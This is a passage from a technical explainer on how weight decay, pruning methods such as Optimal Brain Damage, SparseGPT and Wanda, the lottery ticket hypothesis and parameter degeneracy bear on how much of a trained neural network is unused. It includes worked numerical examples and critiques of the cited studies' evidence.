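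Whether the less efficient circuit vanishes or only shrinks depends on the depth of the network. Multiplying all the weights of a κ-layer ReLU network without biases by c multiplies its output by c^κ. A circuit with output strength w therefore needs a squared norm proportional to w^(2/κ). Suppose that the memorising circuit needs four times the squared norm of the Fourier circuit at equal strength. The penalty is then proportional to

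w_F^(2/κ) + 4 · w_M^(2/κ)

where w_F and w_M are the strengths of the Fourier and memorising circuits. On training pairs only their sum matters. With κ = 1, the cheapest way to reach a given sum is to take 80% from the Fourier circuit and 20% from the memorising one. With κ = 2 the penalty is linear, and the cheapest solution takes everything from the Fourier circuit. Varma and colleagues prove that both outcomes can occur in a simplified model of this kind.

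The theory also explains why the amount of data matters. Memorising each additional training pair requires a larger weight norm, while the Fourier circuit handles new pairs unchanged. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient. Varma and colleagues tested this by training some networks on random labels, which they could only memorise, and others on so much data that nearly all of their output came from the Fourier method. As predicted, the norm needed for a given score rose with dataset size in the memorising networks and stayed flat in the others, although it varied a lot between random starting points.

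A more surprising prediction was that grokking could be reversed. The researchers took networks that had learned the full task and kept training them on a small part of the same data. When that part was below a critical size, accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero. The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the critical size. The researchers also predicted that networks trained on about this much data might end up with a mixture of both circuits. At least 6 of 200 training runs clearly did, with middling accuracy on unseen pairs.

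In this reversal, weight decay removed a correct and general algorithm because the network could memorise the remaining data with smaller weights. Weight decay therefore favours whatever fits the current training data with the smallest weights, which may not be what a developer wants to keep.

Later work supports parts of this account. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes memorisation followed by two stages in which weight decay prunes residual noise and leaves a sparse set of frequencies. Two other results are harder to reconcile with the claim that the strength of weight decay doesn't affect which circuit prevails. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) reports that weight decay acts as a threshold for whether the Fourier structure forms. Earlier, Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained with a modulus of 53 instead of 113 never generalised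 at a weight decay of 1 but did at 5. Weaker decay may lead to the same result but take longer than the experiments ran.

The larger gap is that grokking can happen without weight decay. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites reports of this, and of grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which are not neural networks. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, but less strongly than weight decay does. They also point out that modular addition is unusual in having one memorising solution and one general solution, with nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these vary widely in efficiency and in how fast they are learned.

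### Weight decay in AdamW

Most language models train with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. At each step, every parameter θ changes as follows:

θ ← θ − γ · m̂/(√v̂ + ε) − γλθ

Here γ is the learning rate, m̂ is a running average of the gradient, v̂ is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Weight decay in AdamW shrinks all weights by the same fraction, γλ. If the L2 penalty were part of the loss instead, Adam would divide the penalty's gradient by √v̂ too, so weights with large gradients would shrink less than others.

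With a learning rate of 0.001 and the common setting λ = 0.1, a weight without any gradient halves about every 6,900 steps, compared with every 690 in the grokking experiment. This applies to a neuron that never fires, since its incoming weights receive no gradient. But most useless weights aren't so isolated. Each batch of text gives a slightly different gradient, and because Adam divides by the gradient's recent size, even a very small gradient can keep a weight moving. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, work out a simplified case in which the gradient noise is independent of the weights. The variance of a weight then settles near

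γσ²/(2λ)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. If σ is 1, the typical size of a weight with no useful role is about 0.07 for λ = 0.1 and 0.02 for λ = 1. Stronger decay makes such weights smaller without removing them. The grokking experiment had no such noise from batches, because every step used all the training pairs.

The same calculation shows how weight decay can act as a control on the learning rate. Language models normalise the residual stream before each component takes its input, so doubling everything that goes into the stream does not affect later computation. For the weights that write to the stream, the effect of a step therefore depends on its size relative to the size of the weights. In the simplified case this ratio is √(2γλ), or 1.4% per step for λ = 0.1 and 4.5% for λ = 1. Multiplying either λ or the learning rate by ten changes the ratio by the same amount.

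D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues made a similar but broader argument in *Why do we need weight decay in modern deep learning?* (2024). *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* cites it, along with later studies of learning rates and step sizes, for the view that weight decay in large-scale pretraining mainly affects stability and convergence. Limiting overfitting was important for classical networks because they were trained on the same data many times, whereas language models are often trained on each text only once.

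Some overfitting remains, though. In the plasticity study, the gap between finished models' loss on their training text and their loss on new text shrank steadily as weight decay increased. One simple explanation is that AdamW's weights are in effect a running average of past updates over about 1/(γλ) steps, as Wang and Aitchison pointed out in 2024. With a learning rate of γ = 0.001 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, that is 10,000 steps, so the effect of a text seen once, long before the end of training, tends to fade unless later texts reinforce it.

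### Are more layers in use, or fewer?

Muhtar and colleagues examined how weight decay affects whole layers. The variance of the residual stream tends to grow with depth, so a late layer adds little relative to what is already there. Many late layers in a deep model therefore pass on their input almost unchanged, which researchers call the curse of depth.

To measure how many layers are useful, Muhtar and colleagues record a layer's inputs and outputs, then replace the layer with the linear function that best predicts the outputs from the inputs. The layer counts as useful if the replacement raises the model's loss by more than 10%. The usefulness score is the share of layers that pass. Because the test replaces a layer instead of removing it, a layer that does essential work can still fail if that work is nearly linear.

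The researchers trained models of equal width with 12 to 32 layers on 10 billion tokens each. They report that usefulness, the share of layers counted as useful, fell from 0.75 at 12 layers to 0.53 at 32. Their results table doesn't quite match, as it lists all 12 layers of the shallowest model as useful and 18 of 32 (0.56) in the deepest. Either way, the share fell while the number of useful layers rose, and the deepest model still predicted text best, with a perplexity of 13.47 against 13.72.

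The other 14 layers of that model may still have been in use. A 10% rise in the model's loss would take its perplexity from 13.5 to about 17.5, so a layer could fail the test even if replacing it did noticeable damage. The researchers defend the cutoff by saying very few layers fall near it. But in a separate check on a 32-layer model, 23 layers passed with a cutoff of 5% and only 14 with a cutoff of 20%, so nine layers fell between the two.

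The weight decay experiments used models with 16 layers and 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion tokens. The causal score in the table measures how much skipping a layer changes the contributions of later layers.

| Weight decay | Perplexity | Usefulness | Useful layers out of 16 | Causal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.63 | 0.75 | 12 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 15.20 | 0.75 | 12 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 14.83 | 0.81 | 13 | 0.31 |
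| 1 | 15.55 | 0.69 | 11 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 773.42 | 0.63 | 10 | 0.03 |

The rise in usefulness from 0.75 to 0.81 amounts to a single layer, which would be weak evidence by itself, but the causal score and a measure of the harm from swapping two layers also rose. In a 32-layer model of the same total size, raising weight decay to 0.3 increased usefulness from 0.59 to 0.63, again about one layer, and average accuracy on two benchmarks from 40.0% to 41.4%. At a weight decay of 3, ten layers still counted as useful in a model that had essentially stopped working, which is a reason for caution about the usefulness score.

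Muhtar and colleagues attribute the improvement to sparsity. They argue that weight decay pushes small weights towards zero, which slows the growth of the residual stream and lets the late layers contribute more. The stream's variance fell with stronger decay, but it was lower still at a weight decay of 1, where fewer layers were useful, an effect they call over-dampening. Their main theorem also assumes that the pattern of zeros is independent of the weights, which they acknowledge isn't true when training produces the zeros.

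It is also unclear whether the models became sparse at all. Muhtar and colleagues count a weight as near zero if its absolute value is below a fixed threshold, such as 0.1, 0.01 or 0.0001, and the share of such weights rose with weight decay at every threshold. But it would also rise if all the weights shrank by the same factor. If the weights followed a bell curve with the typical sizes from the simplified calculation above, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 would increase the share below 0.01 from 11% to 35%, although no weight had become less important relative to the others. At λ = 3 the share would be 56%, and the researchers did find most weights below 0.01 at that setting. Their counts are therefore compatible with uniform shrinkage and don't establish that weight decay switched off particular connections.

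### Lower rank and easier fine-tuning

The plasticity study gives better evidence that weight decay can remove structure from a language model. Plasticity here means how well a model learns from further training. The researchers pretrained models from two open families, Llama-2 and OLMo-2, with different amounts of weight decay. The models had 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and were pretrained on either 20 or 140 tokens per parameter. The researchers then fine-tuned and tested the models on twelve tasks, including step-by-step reasoning, commonsense questions and safety training.

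Attention matrices stayed close to full rank at the usual weight decay of 0.1. At 1.0, the rank of the combined query-key matrix, which determines which earlier tokens a head attends to, fell by about half in a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. The combined matrix that determines what information the head passes on stayed close to full rank. In the Llama-2 models, the rank of this second matrix held steady up to a weight decay of 1.0 and then collapsed, along with performance. The theory of L2 on matrix products applies to both matrices, so it doesn't by itself explain why the query-key matrix was so much more sensitive.

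Losing half of the query-key rank did not make the OLMo-2 model harder to adapt. Of the settings tested, 1.0 gave the best average results on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, both for this model and for the three Llama-2 models. For an OLMo-2 model that trained on seven times as much text, the best setting was 0.3. That model also showed most clearly that pretraining loss can be misleading:

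| Weight decay | Loss after pretraining | Compared with 0.1 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.609 | – |
| 0.3 | 2.621 | better |
| 1.0 | 2.706 | better |

The model with the lowest pretraining loss adapted worst of the three. Stronger decay still had an advantage when the researchers varied the learning rates, the batch size and the weight decay used in fine-tuning.

It is less clear that the lower rank was responsible. The researchers conjecture that lower rank keeps a model from fitting noise in the pretraining text. However, stronger decay also reduced overfitting and made information such as a text's topic or sentiment easier for a linear classifier to extract from the model's activations. No experiment in the study changes one of these three effects while holding the others fixed.

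The two language-model studies' results on how much weight decay is too much may be compatible. Muhtar and colleagues found that a value of 1 did harm in the 16-layer models, but they tested nothing between 0.1 and 1 there. In the plasticity study, pretraining loss was lowest at 0.5 or 0.6 for three of the four models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

Neither study found anything like the cleanup in modular addition. There, the network had two complete solutions to the same task, and removing the one with the larger weight penalty did not increase the training loss. In a language model at the usual setting, the decay is ten times weaker, gradient noise keeps useless weights away from zero, and most circuits have no substitute that does everything they do with a smaller penalty. Strong decay can still remove directions from attention matrices. But moderate decay slightly increased the number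 of layers whose work a linear function couldn't replace. A developer who raises weight decay to empty some layers and delete them later may therefore find fewer layers that can be deleted.

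## How do pruning methods choose what to remove?

Weight decay rarely sets any weight in a language model exactly to zero, so a developer who wants a smaller model still has to choose what to delete. Ideally, the developer would keep the set of weights that gives the lowest loss, but, as with the L0 penalty, there are far too many sets to compare. Most pruning methods instead estimate how much removing each weight would increase the loss, and delete the weights with the lowest scores. The methods differ mainly in how much information about the network and its data they use to compute the score.

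### Size and curvature

Magnitude pruning scores each weight by its absolute value, which requires no data and almost no computation. Frantar and Alistarh (2023) note in *SparseGPT* that small image-recognition networks can usually lose half their weights this way with little loss of accuracy. But in OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, magnitude pruning did significant damage once it removed more than 10% of the weights.

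A small weight can matter a lot if the loss is very sensitive to it. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, estimated this sensitivity from second derivatives. If the weights change by a small vector δ, the loss changes by approximately

gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss. At the end of training the gradient is close to zero, so the first term drops out. Optimal Brain Damage (OBD) also ignores every entry of H off the diagonal. The cost of deleting weight q is then

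½ · H_qq · w_q²

Suppose a network has two weights, 0.1 and 0.5, with curvatures of 100 and 1. Magnitude pruning deletes the weight of 0.1, which raises the loss by ½ · 100 · 0.01 = 0.5. OBD deletes the weight of 0.5, which raises the loss by only ½ · 1 · 0.25 = 0.125.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a network with 2,578 parameters that read handwritten digits. Deleting parameters in order of this score raised the loss much less than deleting them in order of size. The sum of the scores predicted the rise in loss well, but only for the first about 800 deletions, or about 30% of the parameters. After that the loss rose faster than predicted, partly because the sum leaves out interactions between the deleted weights. With retraining, the network performed almost as well as before until about 60% of its parameters were gone.

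### Letting other weights compensate

Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS), which Hassibi and Stork introduced in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, uses the whole Hessian. It also adjusts the remaining weights at the moment of deletion, so the score is the cost after the best possible adjustment:

cost = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) · H⁻¹e_q

Here H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, H⁻¹e_q is its q-th column, and δ is the change in all the weights, including the deleted one.

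For example, let both weights equal 1, with a Hessian of

H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

The off-diagonal entries of 0.9 mean that the two weights have nearly the same effect, as they would if they multiplied two inputs that almost always rise and fall together. Deleting one weight and leaving the other unchanged increases the loss by 0.5. Moving the other weight from 1 to 1.9 compensates for most of the deletion. Each diagonal entry of H⁻¹ is 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.26, so with this adjustment the loss increases by only 1/(2 · 5.26), or about 0.095. If the off-diagonal entries were exactly 1, the other weight would move to 2 and the loss would not increase.

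The same example shows why OBD's predictions fail after many deletions. OBD scores each weight at 0.5, so it predicts that deleting both will increase the loss by 1, but the true increase is ½(1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 1) = 1.9.

Compensation also handles the cancelling pair in the six-neuron network, where two copies of relu(x + 1) had output weights of +3 and −3. OBD would rate these two weights as the most important output weights in the network, as zero ablation did. OBS can delete the +3 and move the −3 to zero without raising the error. It can do the same with any one of the six output weights, because the remaining neurons can together reproduce the straight line. This redundancy leaves the Hessian without an inverse, so Hassibi and Stork add a tiny constant to its diagonal.

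They compared the three methods on a nine-weight network that had learned exclusive-or (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1). Each method chose a different weight to delete. Only the network pruned by OBS could still compute the function, and retraining couldn't repair the other two. On three larger logic problems, OBS reduced networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with the same accuracy. Those networks had been trained with weight decay, which is further evidence that weight decay can leave many redundant weights.

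### One layer at a time

A Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. That is about 6.5 million entries for a network like the digit reader, but about 5 × 10¹⁹ for a model with 7 billion parameters. SparseGPT avoids the problem by pruning each layer separately and asking only that the layer's outputs stay close to what they were. If W is the layer's weight matrix and X holds its inputs on some sample text, SparseGPT looks for a sparse matrix Ŵ that makes

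‖WX − ŴX‖²

as small as possible. The Hessian of this error is 2XXᵀ. It has one row and one column per input to the layer, typically a few thousand, and it is the same for every output neuron. Since the error is exactly quadratic, the OBS formulas involve no approximation here.

Each output neuron loses different weights, so each would need its own matrix inverse. Frantar and Alistarh's SparseGPT avoids this by going through the inputs in a fixed order. When it deletes a weight, it adjusts only the weights later in the order to compensate, so all output neurons can share one sequence of inverses. The compensation is a little weaker, but the computation for a layer of width d falls from the order of d⁴ to d³. Pruning OPT-175B took about four hours on one GPU. With half the weights removed, the model's perplexity was 8.21 after SparseGPT and about 43,000 after magnitude pruning, compared with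 8.35 for the original.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, simplified this further. Their method, Wanda, scores the weight from input j to output i as

|W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of squares of input j over the sample text. If the two weights in the OBD example have inputs of size 10 and 1, Wanda gives them scores of 1 and 0.5. Squaring and halving these gives 0.5 and 0.125, the same costs as before. Wanda is in effect OBD applied to the output of each neuron instead of the loss of the whole network. It deletes the same share of every neuron's incoming weights and doesn't adjust the rest. Computing the scores for a 7-billion-parameter model took about half a second, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT.

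An experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that magnitude pruning damages language models mostly because it ignores the size of the inputs. In models with more than about 6 billion parameters, a few features have values around 100 times larger than the rest, so even small weights on them have large effects. When the researchers removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, magnitude pruning within each layer raised the perplexity from 5.68 to 17.29. When they compared weights only with others that had the same input, so that input size could not affect the ranking, it rose to only 8.86. Wanda reached 7.26 and SparseGPT 7.22.

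Compensation matters more at higher sparsity (the share of weights set to zero). Adding a weight update to Wanda made almost no difference at 50% sparsity, but at 70% it lowered perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65.

Later one-shot methods improve either the choice of weights to remove or the repair afterwards. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) describes Wanda++, which adds gradients computed over a whole transformer block. According to *ROSE* (2026), OATS replaces each weight matrix with the sum of a sparse matrix and a low-rank one to preserve unusually large features. *OPTIMA* (2025) keeps the weights another method selected and solves for their best values. At 50% sparsity, this improved average accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of model and method. But perplexity didn't always improve along with accuracy. For Gemma 2 2B pruned with SparseGPT's choices, accuracy rose from 51.24% to 51.60% while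 perplexity worsened from 234.68 to 241.09.

### Removing whole neurons

Scattered zeros save little time on ordinary hardware. One compromise is the 2:4 pattern, in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Nvidia's GPUs can use this pattern to run faster, and Sun and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6 times for individual layers and 1.24 times for a whole 7-billion-parameter model. Structured pruning leaves smaller matrices, which run faster on any hardware.

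To remove a neuron, a developer can replace its activation with a constant and add the constant's contribution to the next layer's biases. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, works out the cost of this replacement when everything after the neuron is linear. The best constant is the neuron's average activation, and the expected squared change in the output is

Var(a_j) · ‖W_j‖²

where a_j is the neuron's activation and W_j is the vector of its outgoing weights.

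Both factors in the score are necessary. For 2·relu(x) on inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance of the activation is 1/12 and the score is 4/12, or about 0.33. If the same neuron is written as 0.02·relu(100x), the variance rises to 833, but the score is still 0.33. Ranking neurons by variance alone would make the second version seem 10,000 times more important. Asiaee rescaled the neurons of ReLU networks in this way, without changing what the networks compute, and compared the neurons that pruning kept before and after. With variance-based pruning, the two sets overlapped about as little as random ones. With the full score, they were identical.

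A pruning method can also replace a neuron with a weighted sum of the remaining neurons, which is the structured counterpart of compensation in OBS. It could then remove either neuron in a duplicate or cancelling pair without changing the network's output, whereas the variance formula gives the cancelling neurons in the six-neuron network the highest scores.

The choice of score matters less if retraining can repair the damage. Asiaee pruned feedforward neurons in the last block of a small image-recognition transformer and then fine-tuned the model. Every method, even random selection, ended within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.62% accuracy. The test was mild because it affected only one block. Developers who prune language models this way often retrain them by distillation, in which the smaller model learns to imitate the original's outputs, as *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) did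 for a Polish language model.

### Pruning in stages and learning the mask

One-shot methods break down when they have to remove nearly everything. At 90% sparsity, SparseGPT alone leaves LLaMA-2-7B with a perplexity above 1,300. The strongest methods of 2026 remove weights gradually and train the model in between, using the loss of the whole model instead of each layer's output error. Two of them follow the same schedule, in which the sparsity after stage i of P is

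S_i = S_final · (1 − (1 − i/P)³)

If the target is to remove 90% of the weights in 32 stages, the first stage removes about 8%, and the first 16 together remove almost 79%. The last 16 remove only another 11% of the original weights, but that is more than half of the weights left at that point, so the model needs more time to adapt.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines this schedule with OBD's score, but replaces the second derivatives with the running average v̂ of each weight's squared gradient. In a trained language model, this average roughly approximates the curvature of the loss with respect to that weight. The Adam optimiser already keeps v̂, so the score, ½ · v̂ · w², needs no extra gradient computation. Because it estimates the effect on the whole model's loss, the method can compare weights across layers and remove more weights from some layers than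 from others. An earlier method, *The Optimal BERT Surgeon* (2022), similarly used a matrix built from gradients to extend OBS to groups of weights.

They also retrained models pruned by older one-shot methods, with the same training budget. The table gives the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B, which is 5.47 before pruning.

| Method | 70% removed | 90% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning, then retraining | 7.72 | 13.18 | 50.40 |
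| SparseGPT, then retraining | 7.74 | 13.41 | 35.53 |
| Gradual pruning with the curvature score | 7.52 | 11.60 | 19.67 |

Without retraining, magnitude pruning at 70% sparsity gave a perplexity of about 44,000, compared with 26 for SparseGPT. With retraining, the difference between them disappears at 70% and 90%, so SparseGPT's more sophisticated score mainly helps when the model isn't retrained. At 99%, the choice of method matters a great deal again. The new score and the gradual schedule both differ from the older methods, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributes.

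Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, use less memory by training only a small, fixed number of adjustments to the weights. They score each weight by its size times its average absolute gradient since the last stage, and the training periods between deletions grow from 8 steps to 248. In their tests, LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 20.98 at 90% sparsity. When they instead pruned in one shot and then applied a recovery method that could still change which weights were zero, perplexity was 30.67 starting from SparseGPT and 38.71 from Wanda, so a poor initial choice is hard to undo completely. These figures aren't comparable with those of Jang and colleagues, who trained all the remaining weights.

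Some methods learn a mask, the list of which components stay, instead of scoring each component. Training adjusts the mask to lower the loss of the whole model. The hard concrete gates described earlier are one way to do this. MaskLLM learns which of the six possible 2:4 patterns to use for each group of four weights. ELSA, the main competitor in Randrianantenaina and colleagues' experiments, optimises the mask and the weights together. It reached a perplexity of 27.98 at 90% sparsity but needed four GPUs, while their method needed one. Researchers also use learned masks to extract circuits, where the goal is to isolate one behaviour rather than preserve all of them.

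### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Pruning normally starts from a trained network. In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed that the smaller network left after pruning could have learned the task by itself, given the right starting values. Suppose a dense network starts from random weights θ₀ and reaches test accuracy a after j training steps. Under their lottery ticket hypothesis, there is a mask m of zeros and ones, with far fewer ones than the network has weights, such that training from m ⊙ θ₀ with the masked weights fixed at zero reaches an accuracy of at least a in at most j steps. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

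"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" describes a way to find "winning tickets", small subnetworks that can match the full network's accuracy when trained on their own. The method trains the full network, deletes the smallest weights, resets the remaining weights to their original starting values, and repeats the cycle. In small networks that classified digits and photographs, this produced winning tickets with less than 10–20% of the original weights. Subnetworks with the same connections but new random starting values learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy, so the connections alone did not explain the result.

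Later work weakened this conclusion. In larger networks, resetting weights to their original values often failed, and Frankle and others found that resetting them to their values from slightly later, between 0.1% and 7% of the way through training, worked better. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, published in 2019 by Zhuang Liu and others, reported that networks left by structured pruning trained just as well from new random values, and that the advantage of the original values disappeared at larger learning rates. In 2020, Alex Renda, Frankle and Carbin showed that keeping the trained weights and repeating the learning-rate schedule works at least as well as resetting. A study of the language model BERT that same year did find matching subnetworks at 40% to 90% sparsity, depending on the task, but they started from pretrained weights rather than random ones.

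The hypothesis also concerns what a small network could learn, not which parts of a trained one are idle, so the weights outside a winning ticket may still contribute to the full network's performance. Finding a ticket this way doesn't save any training, because it requires training the full network first, usually several times.

### Dependence on calibration data

All these methods except magnitude pruning measure importance on particular data. One-shot methods use a small sample called the calibration set. For SparseGPT and Wanda, this is 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of web text. *Compressing Language Models for Specialized Domains* (2025) and *Multilingual Brain Surgeon* (2024) both give the layer's Hessian as a product of its calibration inputs with themselves, so text outside the sample doesn't affect which weights are kept.

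In the six-neuron network, for example, the neuron relu(x − 5) has the largest output weight, so magnitude pruning would delete that weight last. But OBD, SparseGPT and Wanda would all score it at zero on inputs from 0 to 1, even though the neuron affects the network's output for inputs above 5.

In a language model, a feature could fire strongly on only one token in a million. A calibration set of 262,144 tokens has a 77% chance of missing it. If the feature appears once, with a value of 30, its size in Wanda's formula is 30, while a feature with a value of 1 on every token has a size of 512. Weights on the rare feature therefore score about one-seventeenth as high as equally large weights on the common one.

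Sun and colleagues found that Wanda works almost as well with one calibration passage as with 128, with perplexities of 7.66 and 7.26 respectively. This suggests that the typical size of an input is easy to estimate. The result is weak evidence about rare features, because perplexity was measured on ordinary Wikipedia text.

Some scores depend on the choice of data even more directly. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, prune models built for mathematics or programming, and score each neuron by

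(average activation on target prompts − average activation on distractor prompts) / standard deviation

For a mathematics model, the targets are mathematics problems and the distractors are general questions and everyday dialogue. A neuron that is essential for conversation can get a very low score, and would get a high one if the two sets of prompts were swapped. The researchers left programming out of the distractors for mathematics because the two skills may share neurons. The scores identify neurons that matter for the target task. Removing the highest-scoring neurons, about 10% of the total, made the models collapse, while removing the lowest-scoring 10% reduced the larger mathematics model's accuracy only from 94.5% to 92.2%.

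### Why a low score doesn't mean a part has no function

Even on the calibration data, a score describes only the effect of a small change or a single deletion while the rest of the network stays the same. Suppose the two neurons in the earlier example, which back each other up through 1 − relu(1 − a − b), both output 0.9. The result is then 1 with both neurons, 0.9 with one and 0 with neither. When both are present, the ReLU is off, so slightly changing either neuron's output weight has no effect. The curvature is therefore zero, OBD scores both weights zero, and a method that deletes all low-scoring weights at once would remove the pair. One advantage of pruning in stages is that the scores can be recomputed between deletions. Here, the first deletion would turn the ReLU on, so the second weight would no longer score zero.

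SparseGPT and Wanda would make the opposite mistake. They are designed to preserve the total that goes into the ReLU, which is −0.8, even though any total below zero gives the same output. Both weights would therefore seem to matter, when one is almost enough. Layer-by-layer scores can thus miss redundancy that only appears later in the network.

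## How much of a trained network is unused?

SparseGPT can delete half the weights of OPT-175B without making its predictions worse, but it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, so half of the model wasn't necessarily unused. The six-neuron network can lose three neurons if the remaining weights stay fixed, and five if they can be adjusted. The number of removable parts therefore depends on the removal method as well as the network.

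A count of removable weights can also miss surplus parameters entirely. Suppose a network computes (w₁ + w₂)·x and both weights equal 1. Deleting either weight halves the output, so neither seems removable. But the output depends only on their sum, so raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves every output unchanged. The network has two parameters but uses only one combination of them. Researchers call it degeneracy when a network's parameters can move in some direction in parameter space without changing its behavior.

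### Where degeneracy comes from

Bushnaq and colleagues describe three sources of degeneracy. One is linear dependence between the activations in a layer. On inputs from 0 to 1, all six activations in the six-neuron network are linear combinations of two functions, the constant 1 and x, so there are four dependencies. Each dependency leaves one output weight free to vary as long as the others compensate. If the next layer had 100 neurons instead of a single output, each dependency would free 100 weights.

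Flat directions also arise when the later layers depend only on certain combinations of a layer's values. For example, if they depend only on the sum of two values, changing the weights before that layer so that one value rises and the other falls by the same amount has no effect on the output. Each such case gives one flat direction for every input to the layer. "Flat" means only that the curvature is zero, so a larger change may still affect the output.

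The third source is ReLU neurons that fire on the same inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues call these neurons synchronized. When they fire, they all act linearly, so a developer can mix their incoming weights and undo the mixing in the next layer. A block of k synchronized neurons has up to k² free directions, k of which come from rescaling each neuron separately. If all the neurons in a layer are synchronized, a single matrix could do everything the layer does. Attention heads that always attend to the same positions have a similar freedom.

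These counts can overlap, so adding them up may overstate the degeneracy. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore define an effective parameter count that covers every source at once:

N_eff(ε) = 2ε · d/dε log V(ε)

Here V(ε) is the volume of the region around the trained parameters in which the network's outputs change by less than ε. If k parameters each have a quadratic effect and the rest have none, the volume grows in proportion to ε^(k/2), and the formula gives k. It gives 1 for the network with two weights.

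The count depends on the tolerance ε. Suppose that changing a parameter by w changes the outputs by 0.01w² + w⁴. At a tolerance of 0.01, the w⁴ term dominates and the parameter counts as about half a parameter. At a tolerance of 0.000001, the w² term dominates and the parameter counts as one. Bushnaq and colleagues leave the choice of ε open but suggest that it could match the variation between networks trained on the same task from different random starting points.

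They also argue that such parameters hide a network's structure, and their proof shows how to remove some of them. In the six-neuron network, relu(x) and relu(x + 1) can express the other four activations on inputs from 0 to 1, so the output weights of those four can be set to zero. For synchronized neurons, the proof chooses new variables so that the connections within each block reduce to one input per variable. For every free direction from these two sources, at least one connection can be removed.

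The proof covers exact degeneracies in feedforward ReLU networks, and the rewritten network matches the original only on the data used to find the dependencies. The proof also doesn't show that a network with fewer connections is easier for a person to understand.

### Counting directions instead of weights

Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, measure how many directions a trained network needs. They call the result the behavioral recovery rank and compute it in four steps:

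1. They measure how strongly small changes to the parameters affect the network's outputs on a sample of inputs. This gives a Hessian like the one in Optimal Brain Damage (OBD), but for the change in the outputs instead of the training loss.
2. They sort the Hessian's eigenvectors, which are directions in parameter space, from those that affect the outputs most to those that affect them least.
3. They start from a reference point, such as all parameters at zero, and restore the trained values along the first k directions only.
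4. They look for the smallest k at which the network's performance comes within a chosen tolerance.

In the network that computes (w₁ + w₂)·x, changing both weights by equal amounts in the same direction has the largest effect, and changing them by equal amounts in opposite directions has none. If both weights are set to zero, restoring only their component along the first direction recovers both exactly, so the rank is 1. Pruning without adjusting the remaining weights would have to keep both.

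The main experiment used a "teacher" network with random weights, ten inputs, ten hidden ReLU neurons and ten outputs. "Student" networks with 3 to 20 hidden neurons learned to reproduce its outputs. Each additional neuron gives a student 21 more parameters: ten incoming weights, a bias and ten outgoing weights. Each added neuron raised the recovery rank by 10.8 directions up to the teacher's width, but by only 1.7 beyond it. These figures assume that the change occurs at ten neurons. Estimating its position from the data gave 9.5 neurons, with a 90% confidence interval from 8.6 to 11.3.

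Pruning did not find this surplus, whether by magnitude, by OBD or by removing whole neurons one by one. With all three methods, the number of parameters that had to be kept continued to grow as the students became wider than the teacher. The researchers propose that each unneeded direction mixes many parameters, so no individual weight or neuron is superfluous.

A further test only partly supports this. When the researchers refitted the output layer after every removal, the number of parameters kept by neuron removal stopped growing with width. So some of the surplus could be removed as whole neurons, as long as other weights could compensate. Magnitude pruning and OBD still kept more parameters in wider students. Refitting is a large change to the network, because the output layer holds about half the weights.

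The slowdown also depends on the tolerance. When the students had to reach a much lower error, the rank kept growing beyond the teacher's width, because many directions with small effects then affect whether a student meets the tolerance, and wider students have more of them. The rank is also larger than the smallest possible number of directions. Choosing directions by their estimated contribution to the trained network's outputs, instead of by curvature alone, roughly halved the number.

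In networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, by contrast, the recovery rank grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, though it remained a small fraction of that number. These networks had two hidden layers of 32 to 160 neurons each, and between about 26,500 and 153,000 parameters in total. Matveev and colleagues take the growth as a sign that capacity still limits these networks, so extra width adds useful directions.

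That reading doesn't fit well with the accuracies, which were 95.3% for the narrowest network and between 96.7% and 97.1% for all the others. Training may instead spread much the same function over more directions when more are available. The researchers trained without weight decay, so nothing in these experiments discouraged this. They also trained only one network per width and used accuracy thresholds no higher than 92%, which is close to what a linear classifier achieves.

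Matveev and colleagues acknowledge a more basic weakness in the measure. Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights can change which directions have the most curvature, so two networks that compute the same function can have different recovery ranks. A low rank also doesn't directly make a network smaller, since storing one direction takes as many numbers as storing the whole network. The comparison may also understate how much pruning can remove, because the pruning methods were one-shot, with no further training.

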